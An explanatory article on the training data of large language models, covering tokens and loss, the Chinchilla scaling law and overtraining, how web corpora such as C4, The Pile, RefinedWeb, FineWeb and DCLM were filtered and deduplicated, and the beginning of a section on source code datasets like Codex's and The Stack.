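# Training Data for Frontier Language Models: Web Text, Code, Scientific Data and Their Limits

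## How language models use training data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Current models have billions of parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. Training adjusts them to make the model's estimates fit a body of existing text, so the choice of text strongly influences what the model can do. Since 2018, developers have taken most of this text from the web, then deliberately added source code, mathematics, scientific papers and, most recently, data from experiments.

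### Tokens and prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A space before a word is part of the token. Common words mostly stay whole, while rare ones are split into several tokens. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) found that "trumpet" takes one token and "flugelhorn" four, and that only 6,015 entries in an American English word list fit into a single token.

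Most words in running text are common, so the average is better than that list suggests. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) puts a token at about 0.8 of an English word, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives 0.75. At those rates, a trillion tokens is 750 to 800 billion words. Common tokenizers (the programs that do the splitting) produce from 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte of text, so corpus sizes in tokens from two developers are only roughly comparable.

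During training, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats the process at the next position. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the text supplies both the input and the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

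Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. A model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text, and lower is better.

This first and longest stage is pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches the model to do both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example tasks and answers, then tune it towards responses that people prefer. They may also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal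 scores the results. Reinforcement learning generates training data as it runs, so its need for existing text is quite different from that of pretraining.

### Epochs and mixture weights

A corpus, the collection of text prepared for training, usually combines several sources, and developers rarely draw on them in proportion to their size. They give each source a mixture weight, which is the share of training tokens drawn from it. An epoch is one full pass over a source. The number of epochs for a source is its mixture weight times the total number of training tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the source.

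*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the data mixture for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The weights and epochs below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Source | Mixture weight | Epochs | Tokens in source (approx.) | Share of corpus (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
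| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 45% | 1.24 | 510 billion | 22% |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 | 560 billion | 24% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 10% | 0.77 | 180 billion | 8% |
| News | 10% | 0.21 | 670 billion | 28% |
| GitHub (source code) | 4% | 0.13 | 430 billion | 18% |
| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 | 4 billion | 0.2% |

Code made up nearly 20% of the corpus but only 4% of the data used in training. Wikipedia was a tiny fraction of the corpus, but the model trained on all of it more than three times. The data a developer has collected is therefore a fairly poor guide to what the model learned from.

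It is tempting to tell the history of training data as web, then code, then science. As an account of what the corpora contained, that is wrong. Chinchilla's had code in it in 2022, and The Pile, a public corpus from 2020, already held both GitHub repositories and medical papers. The sequence describes what developers deliberately sought out and gave weight to. The table has no line for mathematics, for instance, whereas the training mixture in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives mathematics 20% and scientific and technical papers another 5%, with 60% for web text and instruction examples. (The comparison exaggerates the shift somewhat. The later mixture is a choice selection of 50 billion tokens from the data behind the open model OLMo 2, far smaller than a full pretraining corpus.)

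The weights given to different data sources can also change during a training run. SmolLM3, a small open model that van Duijn and colleagues use as an example, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages, each with a different blend of web text, mathematics and code. Developers usually begin with general web text and move towards harder material later.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Before 2022, developers trained nearly all large models on around 300 billion tokens and spent additional computing power on more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had given similar advice in 2020, recommending that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the question again by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They attributed the error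 in the earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model and should shrink on a schedule matched to the length of the run. The earlier experiments had used one schedule for all lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and led the researchers to underestimate the value of adding data.

They fitted the final loss L to a formula in two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

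L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is never fully predictable, since a writer could have gone on in several ways. The fitted value was 1.69.
- A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, which can capture only so many patterns. The fit gave A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the penalty for learning from a limited sample of text in a limited number of steps. Here B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

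Gopher and Chinchilla, its successor, used about the same compute and show how the terms trade off. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.08, but its data penalty is lower, at 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

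Because the exponents are small, adding data reduces the data penalty slowly. With b = 0.28, doubling the data removes about 18% of the penalty, and halving the penalty takes roughly twelve times as many tokens.

Training compute, C, is measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, and the result by six, gives a good approximation: C = 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this formula with a detailed count for six model sizes and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

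With compute fixed, a larger model means fewer tokens, and somewhere between the extremes lies the lowest loss. Their experiments put the optimum where parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

- D = 20 × 70 billion = 1.4 trillion tokens
- C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Those are Chinchilla's figures. The rule also means that a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens, because if N is always D/20, then D is the square root of 20C/6.

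The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant across budgets only if the exponents a and b are equal. The published values, 0.34 and 0.28, differ enough to matter at large scale. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the fitted formula gives 4.1 trillion tokens, about 61 per parameter, while the most direct of the Chinchilla team's three methods, reading the best runs off the training curves, gives 1.5 trillion. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found the published fit inconsistent with the other two methods. It also cites work in which better data lowered the optimal ratio. The constants above show how the terms behave but are not reliable for much else. The evidence for the 20-to-1 rule comes from the other two methods and from the success of Chinchilla itself. All the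 experiments behind the rule used less than one epoch of data, so the law as written does not cover a developer who has run out of fresh text.

### Why developers overtrain

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is large for a popular product. Producing a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N, so running the model will have used more compute than training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, reaching 4.2 trillion tokens would take about five weeks.

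A smaller model is cheaper to run, and extra data can make up for at least part of the loss in size. Developers therefore overtrain models, which means they choose a model below the compute-optimal size and train it on far more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Doubov and Frankle, 2024) found that, when the cost of use is included, the right choice may be hundreds or even thousands of tokens per parameter. It also found that the original Chinchilla formula fits such long runs poorly, so its loss predictions at those ratios are imprecise.

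Many recent models have been trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 for each of its 8 billion parameters. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so it makes sense to count only the active parameters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists about 480 tokens per active parameter for Kimi K2, 650 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 700 for GLM-4.5. All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The mixture design raises the optimal ratio above 20, but according to the same paper, the optimum is still far below these figures.

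Letting a model try a problem many times strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the same training budget and the same budget for answering, so smaller models got more attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters had about 27 attempts per question and found the right word 49.9% of the time. The best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, had about two attempts and found it 27.3% of the time. By the 6ND formula, the small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the results to the largest systems requires extrapolation. Overtrained models were also harder to fine-tune, which lowered the recommended ratio, though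 it stayed above 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have called for 5.6 trillion tokens, so overtraining multiplied the need for data almost sixfold.

### Three ways a source can fail

People who speak of "running out of data" may mean any of three things, and the remedies have little in common.

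A source is used up when all of its usable text has gone into training, so further training on it repeats text. The number of epochs, or passes through the source, shows whether this has happened. In 2022, Chinchilla had used up Wikipedia, at 3.40 epochs, but had used very little of its available GitHub code. How soon a source is used up also depends on the developer, since stricter filtering leaves less usable text.

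A source is closed off when it contains text that might well be useful for training but that developers cannot access or are not allowed to use. Search engines do not index most of what people post on Facebook or Instagram, and private messages are even harder to access. Villalobos and colleagues argue that training on such material would gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. They add that the material is split among several companies, so probably no single training run could use all of it. Owners can also close off open sources by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, or by going to court, which reduces the text available to developers without changing estimates of how much text exists.

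The remaining possibility is that more data from a source no longer helps, even though plenty is left and available to use. This limit is more severe than the diminishing returns already built into the scaling law. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023) on part of Common Crawl, the public archive from which developers make most web corpora. Ordinary filters cut the text to a fifth of its original size, and a further quality measure removed half of what was left. Training on the remaining tenth gave the best results, and adding back the discarded text appeared to bring no benefit over repeating that tenth.

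A developer who has used all the data in a source can repeat it, rewrite it or generate similar data. Using a closed source requires a licence, payment or a favourable court ruling. If more text would not improve the model, the developer has to find a different kind of data.

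## From 2018: Text scraped from the web

When developers began to train large language models, the web held far more text than any other source, but most of it was unusable. Researchers had usually trained models on a single kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, was many orders of magnitude larger than those collections. OpenAI's researchers tried it while preparing GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but rejected it because too many of the pages made no sense. Since then, work on web text has mostly concerned what to remove.

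### WebText and C4

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to choose the pages for their dataset, WebText. They collected pages that users had linked to if the link had at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), which gave them 45 million links. After they excluded links made after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest, they had about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They also removed Wikipedia, because many tests use its articles and a model might otherwise see test material during training.

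GPT-2's developers wanted varied text because web pages often contain small demonstrations of a task. For example, an article may quote a politician in French and then translate the quotation. A model that learns to predict such pages learns something about translation. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling tests without using any of the tests' own training data.

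A Google team instead cleaned Common Crawl with simple rules. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the archive was producing about 20 TB of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. The team built its corpus, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), from the April 2019 crawl. Its rules kept only lines that ended in closing punctuation and pages with at least five sentences. They removed any page that contained an obscene word from a fixed list, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket. The last rule was meant to remove code, since curly brackets are common in programming languages and rare in prose. The rules kept 745 GB of the 6.1 TB of English text, or 12%.

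To test whether the cleaning helped, the team trained identical models of about 220 million parameters, each on 34 billion tokens from a different collection. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests, the model scored 71.4 with C4 and 68.0 with the uncleaned text. A Reddit-filtered collection like WebText also gave 71.4, but twelve months of crawl data had yielded only 17 GB of it. Wikipedia plus a collection of e-books did best, at 73.2. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, whose largest source of passages was fiction, so the result is weak evidence that curated text is better in general.

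### GPT-3's mixture and The Pile

For GPT-3, OpenAI returned to Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the team cut 45 TB of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 down to 570 GB by keeping pages that resembled a set of trusted collections and removing near copies. The team then added four curated sources and trained on most of them far out of proportion to their size. The table gives the paper's figures for a training run of 300 billion tokens and each source's share of the whole corpus.

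| Source | Tokens | Share of corpus (approx.) | Mixture weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (an enlarged WebText) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Training passed through Wikipedia more than three times and left more than half of the filtered crawl unused. The team accepted a little overfitting to the repeated text in exchange for higher-quality data overall. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since WebText2's weight and size imply about 3.5 epochs rather than the reported 2.9.

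DeepMind tested seven mixtures of training data for Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that one did well on every measure: 50% web pages filtered by DeepMind, 30% books, 10% news and 10% C4. Chinchilla's mixture was nearly the same.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), from the research group EleutherAI, took the idea furthest, assembling 825 GiB of text in 22 parts. Training on the full mixture meant one pass over the general web pages and the code, three over Wikipedia, and between one and a half and two and a half over everything else. The sizes and weights below are sums of the paper's figures, but the grouping is not the paper's.

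| Kind of text | Parts | Size (GiB) | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pile-CC (from Common Crawl), OpenWebText2 | 290 | 28.1% |
| Research papers, abstracts and grants | PubMed Central, ArXiv, PubMed Abstracts, PhilPapers, NIH ExPorter | 170 | 27.1% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 118 | 15.0% |
| Code and technical questions | GitHub, Stack Exchange | 127 | 12.7% |
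| Court opinions and patents | FreeLaw, USPTO Backgrounds | 74 | 9.8% |
| Speech, chat and email | OpenSubtitles, Ubuntu IRC, EuroParl, Hacker News, YouTube Subtitles, Enron Emails | 32 | 4.5% |
| Encyclopedia | Wikipedia | 6 | 1.5% |
| Mathematics problems | DM Mathematics | 8 | 1.2% |

Gao and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 GB samples of three corpora: The Pile, raw Common Crawl, and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered to keep text that resembles Wikipedia. They measured loss in bits per byte, which can be compared across models with different tokenizers. On held-out text from The Pile, the Pile model's loss was 0.94, compared with 1.13 for the raw-crawl model and 1.33 for the CC-100 model. The Pile model had an advantage on this text because it had trained on text from the same 22 sources. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last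 word of a passage, the Pile model did only slightly better than the CC-100 model, scoring 50.1% to its 49.7%.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports that most developers by then believed a capable model needed books, technical papers and other curated text, and that web pages alone, however well cleaned, would produce a worse one. If they were right, data would become a problem fairly soon, because each curated source needs its own processing and yields a limited amount of text, and licensed sources also bring legal difficulties.

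### From raw crawl to training text

The usefulness of web text for training depended on how well developers could clean it. FineWeb, a corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a good example because its developers tested nearly every step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes these tests. Guilherme Penedo led both FineWeb and the earlier RefinedWeb. For each choice, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on different versions of the data, usually on 28 billion tokens, and compared the scores. They trained more than 70 models in all.

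**Text extraction.** Common Crawl publishes both the raw pages and its own plain-text version. The plain text is convenient but full of menus and boilerplate, so the FineWeb team ran the raw pages through trafilatura, a program meant to extract only the main content. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this choice on model performance. Its main score, Core, averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. Models trained on trafilatura's output scored 24.5, compared with 20.7 for those trained on Common Crawl's plain text, a large gain for a step that involves no judgement about which pages are good.

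**Language and basic rules.** A blocklist removed adult sites. A small, fast classifier called fastText then estimated each page's language, and the team kept those that scored at least 0.65 for English. Rules from Gopher's corpus removed pages with heavy repetition or other signs that they were not natural prose. These steps left 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web. Such filtering removes most documents. In RefinedWeb, where the first steps were much the same, 48% of documents remained after language detection and 23% after the rules.

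**Deduplication.** Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. For two documents, the chance that their smallest numbers agree equals s, the share of all their distinct runs that appear in both. FineWeb used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8, and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agreed in at least one group. The chance of that is:

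P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two documents that share 90% of their runs are almost certain to match. The chance is 77% for documents that share 75% of their runs and 5% for those that share 50%. The program then keeps one document from each cluster of matches.

The FineWeb team first deduplicated across all 96 snapshots, working from newest to oldest and removing any text that had already appeared in a newer snapshot. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, yet the resulting model was barely better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text that was kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text that was removed. The model trained on the removed text was better, and the text that was kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for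 years and appear in many snapshots, while much of the text that appears only once is junk.

The team settled for removing duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear dozens of times in FineWeb. The gap between 20 trillion and 4 trillion tokens roughly indicates how much of the corpus is repetition.

**Further rules.** C4's rule about closing punctuation would have removed 30% of the tokens, so the team left it out. The other C4 rules, including the ban on curly brackets, removed about 7%. The team then compared more than 50 statistics between the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot from the failed experiment, looking for values typical of the bad one. This suggested 16 rules, three of which improved results in training. Those three remove pages where almost no lines end in punctuation, where at least a tenth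 of the characters are in repeated lines, or where at least two thirds of the lines are very short. Together they cut another 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

**Classifier scoring.** Rules can detect a list of keywords but not a fluent page with no useful content. To build a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the team used the model Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a classifier that needed much less compute to imitate those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

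| Stage | Tokens left (approx.) | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, blocklist, English only, basic rules | 36 trillion | – |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| C4's rules, without the punctuation rule | 18.6 trillion | 93% |
| Three further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 78% |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

The classifier is by far the strictest step in the table, and Li and colleagues found that how developers build it matters a lot. Their project, DataComp-LM or DCLM, fixes the training method so that only the data varies. It started with 240 trillion tokens, the text of all of Common Crawl before 2023. They compared filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the text each one kept. With only rules and deduplication, the model scored 27.5. Also choosing pages by how many other pages link to them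 lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, and a simple fastText classifier did best, at 30.2.

A classifier of this kind learns from examples of good text. The GPT-3 team had used its trusted collections as the examples. When Li and colleagues used a similar set to filter pages for a model with 7 billion parameters, the model scored 37.5. Using Wikipedia alone gave 35.7, while combining instructions and their answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms gave 41.0. Similarity to clear explanations was therefore a better guide than similarity to reference works. The score of 41.0 came from keeping the best 10% of pages, and keeping the best 20% lowered it to 38.7. The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, had 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw text.

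### Web text against curated text

The RefinedWeb team had already challenged the case for curated text in 2023, using web text filtered only by rules and deduplication. The team trained models of the same design on different corpora, set the number of tokens by the Chinchilla rule, and averaged each model's accuracy on six tests of common sense, reading and school science.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
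|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before rules and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after rules only | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, finished | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on raw web text did slightly worse than models trained on The Pile, while those trained on cleaned web text did better, even though Penedo and colleagues had removed Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-known sources from it. Larger models trained on the cleaned text, with up to 7.5 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, matched GPT-3 models on a wider set of tests. The researchers also trained their own model on The Pile for 350 billion tokens. It did about as well as another group's Pile model, so the training set-up probably does not explain the difference between the web and Pile results.

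A further experiment suggests that cleaning, and not just the source of the text, explains the result. When the team applied RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication to The Pile, adjusting the rules to spare books and code, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing about two thirds of the gap to RefinedWeb. The process also removed 66% of The Pile. Curated corpora had been cleaned much less strictly than RefinedWeb, despite their reputation for quality.

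DCLM is the most informative test because it measures what curated text adds to web text of varying quality. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, first on web text alone and then with a third of the data from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. The figures are Core scores.

| Web text | Web only | With one third curated text |
|---|---|---|
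| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's Common Crawl portion | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The curated sources improved every corpus except the best one, DCLM, and they helped least where the web text was already good. RefinedWeb also improved, which suggests that its claim about The Pile was right but that its web text had not yet made curated text unnecessary. With DCLM's stricter selection, the average page from the curated sources was apparently less useful than the web page it replaced, at least on these tests.

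Larger training runs show the same pattern. A model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, the exam-style test, where guessing gives 25%. One trained on FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. Li and colleagues compared corpora using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 51%. Their final model, with 7 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion training tokens, scored 64%. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with more than six times the compute.

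Despite the success of web text, the final DCLM model and the Falcon models were also trained on other data. Li and colleagues added a code corpus and a mathematics corpus to make the DCLM model broadly useful, and they raised mathematics to 30% of the mixture near the end of training. RefinedWeb was built for the Falcon models, but *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a training corpus of 3.5 trillion tokens that was 84% web and 16% curated.

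"Quality" in these experiments also partly means likeness to the tests. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects material at primary and middle school level, and scores improved most on tests made up of school and exam questions. Models trained on the selected text predict Wikipedia and academic text better than FineWeb models do, but they are worse at predicting social media and the general web. The classifier also cut back text on business, law, entertainment and travel. This selection suits a developer who wants a model that passes exams, but it may not suit one who wants a model of how people write.

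### Developments in 2025 and 2026

More recent pipelines have kept this basic design. *FLUX* (2026) calls them largely homogeneous and, like the FineWeb team, uses rules to catch noise and classifiers to catch fluent but empty text. The biggest change is in how much computing developers use to score documents. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the model of that name, which was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers took Common Crawl data up to October 2025, applied the usual language filter and MinHash, and then used fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, to score every document on factual accuracy, information density, depth and several other qualities.

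The web is still the largest source even when developers have plenty of alternatives. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, lists 8.1 trillion tokens of web pages in a pool of about 9 trillion. The final training mixture had 6 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs. The developers used more than four fifths of the PDF text they had, but the mixture had only a little over half as many web tokens as the pool. They also repeated the better web pages more often, so selection now affects how many times a model is trained on a page as well as whether the page is included.

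Public corpora also share text with one another, so adding up their advertised sizes overstates how much a developer can get from them. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model meant for phones and similar devices, reports that removing copies from a combination of several public corpora cut 11.6% of the tokens. It attributes most of that to overlap between corpora derived from Common Crawl, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

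Fresh crawls also add less new text than their size suggests. *RefinedGAW* (2026) covers 26 crawls of the German academic web, whose 1.88 billion captures of web pages yielded 111 million distinct texts, or 5.9%. PDFs, which most web corpora leave out, made up 9% of the distinct documents but 27% of the tokens because they are much longer. The 5.9% share will not carry over exactly to all of Common Crawl, because these crawls cover one part of one country's web and universities may change their pages less often than other sites do.

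### Subjects that the crawl covers thinly

The 2% of the crawl that was kept does not cover everything a model needs. *The Pile* sorted the text of its Common Crawl portion by topic and found plenty of politics, education, sport and entertainment, but very little programming, logic, physics or law. Its loss measurements show the effect on models. The table compares the losses, in bits per byte, of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and the three small models described earlier.

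| Test text | GPT-3 (175 billion) | CC-100 (1.3 billion) | Raw crawl (1.3 billion) | The Pile (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| arXiv papers | 0.77 | 1.82 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| GitHub code | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics problems | 2.02 | 3.18 | 2.62 | 1.52 |

GPT-3 was far better than the small Pile model on ordinary web pages, as expected given that it is more than 100 times larger. The two were level on code, and the small model was well ahead on mathematics problems, so for these subjects a modest amount of relevant text did as much as a hundredfold increase in parameters. The scores for GPT-3 and the small models come from separate evaluations, so a difference of a few hundredths means little, but the gap in mathematics is much larger.

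The same table shows a drawback of filtering. Models trained on CC-100, the cleaner of the two web corpora, do better on LAMBADA than models trained on the raw crawl, but much worse on code, papers and mathematics. Gao and colleagues suspect that the cause is CC-100's filter, which discards pages that differ too much from Wikipedia, as pages of source code or equations do. C4's rule about curly brackets excluded code deliberately, and FineWeb still applied it in 2024. Filters meant to clean the web for prose are therefore partly responsible for the shortage of technical text in web corpora.

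Better general filtering has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weak at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, reports that models trained on several different mixtures all predicted web text about equally well. However, leaving out code made predictions of code worse, and adding more papers and Wikipedia made predictions of scientific text better. A developer who tests a model only on ordinary web pages can therefore miss the loss of a skill.

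*CuraWeb* (2026) still describes filtered web corpora as full of low-value text and badly unbalanced between subjects, and its pipeline sets different thresholds for different domains to keep rare but useful pages. The company Reflection went further with Beam, an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, by curating web pages, code, and scientific text and PDFs separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) credits this with preserving valuable science, mathematics and code.

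OpenAI did not deliberately collect code to train GPT-2 or GPT-3. GPT-3 could sometimes write plausible programs because some of the web pages that passed the filter happened to contain code. The shortage of code was one reason early models were poor at programming and mathematics. Developers also trained them on far less text of every kind than they used for later models, and had not yet begun training models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers.

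## From 2021: Source code from public repositories

OpenAI's researchers had seen GPT-3 write simple Python functions, and they expected a model trained deliberately on code to do far better. Code was easy to find because programmers had spent years publishing their work on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories (project folders with the history of changes to them). *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes code as more structured, less noisy and better on average than web text, and models often reach a lower loss when they train on code.

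Code now typically makes up 10% to 30% of a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus, according to the same paper. Meta raised the share from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3. Developers include code because they want models that can program, and many also believe that training on code improves a model's reasoning about other things. There is overwhelming evidence that it improves programming, but the evidence that it improves other reasoning is mixed.

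### Codex and HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the training of Codex, OpenAI's first family of models for programming. In May 2020, the team collected 179 GB of distinct Python files, each under 1 MB, from 54 million public GitHub repositories. It discarded files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. It then fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code. GPT-3's tokenizer used many tokens for indentation, so the team added tokens for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens by about 30%.

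The researchers also wrote a new test, HumanEval, because earlier work had often scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, and similar-looking programs can behave differently. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a function to complete, a description of what it should do and several tests (7.7 on average). A solution counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones.

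The score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts works. To estimate it, the researchers generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random all fail. If the model solves a problem in 20 of its 200 attempts, that problem's pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 66%.

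| Model | Code in training data | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | Incidental | 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 8% (The Pile) | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex (300 million) | Fine-tuned on Python | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | Fine-tuned on Python | 28.8% | 70.2% |

GPT-J's result is perhaps the most informative, because its developers had not built it for programming, yet a corpus with 8% code was enough for it to score well above GPT-3. The smallest Codex model in the table scored slightly higher than GPT-J with a twentieth of the parameters.

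Codex trained faster when it started from GPT-3 than when it was trained on code from scratch, but its final results were no better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code dataset was so large that earlier training on prose added little.

### The Stack and StarCoder

OpenAI did not release its code dataset, but BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built a public one called The Stack. The team downloaded 137 million repositories between November 2021 and June 2022 (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, *The Stack*, 2022). These held 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were distinct. The rest were exact copies, because programmers routinely clone whole projects and copy other people's code into their own.

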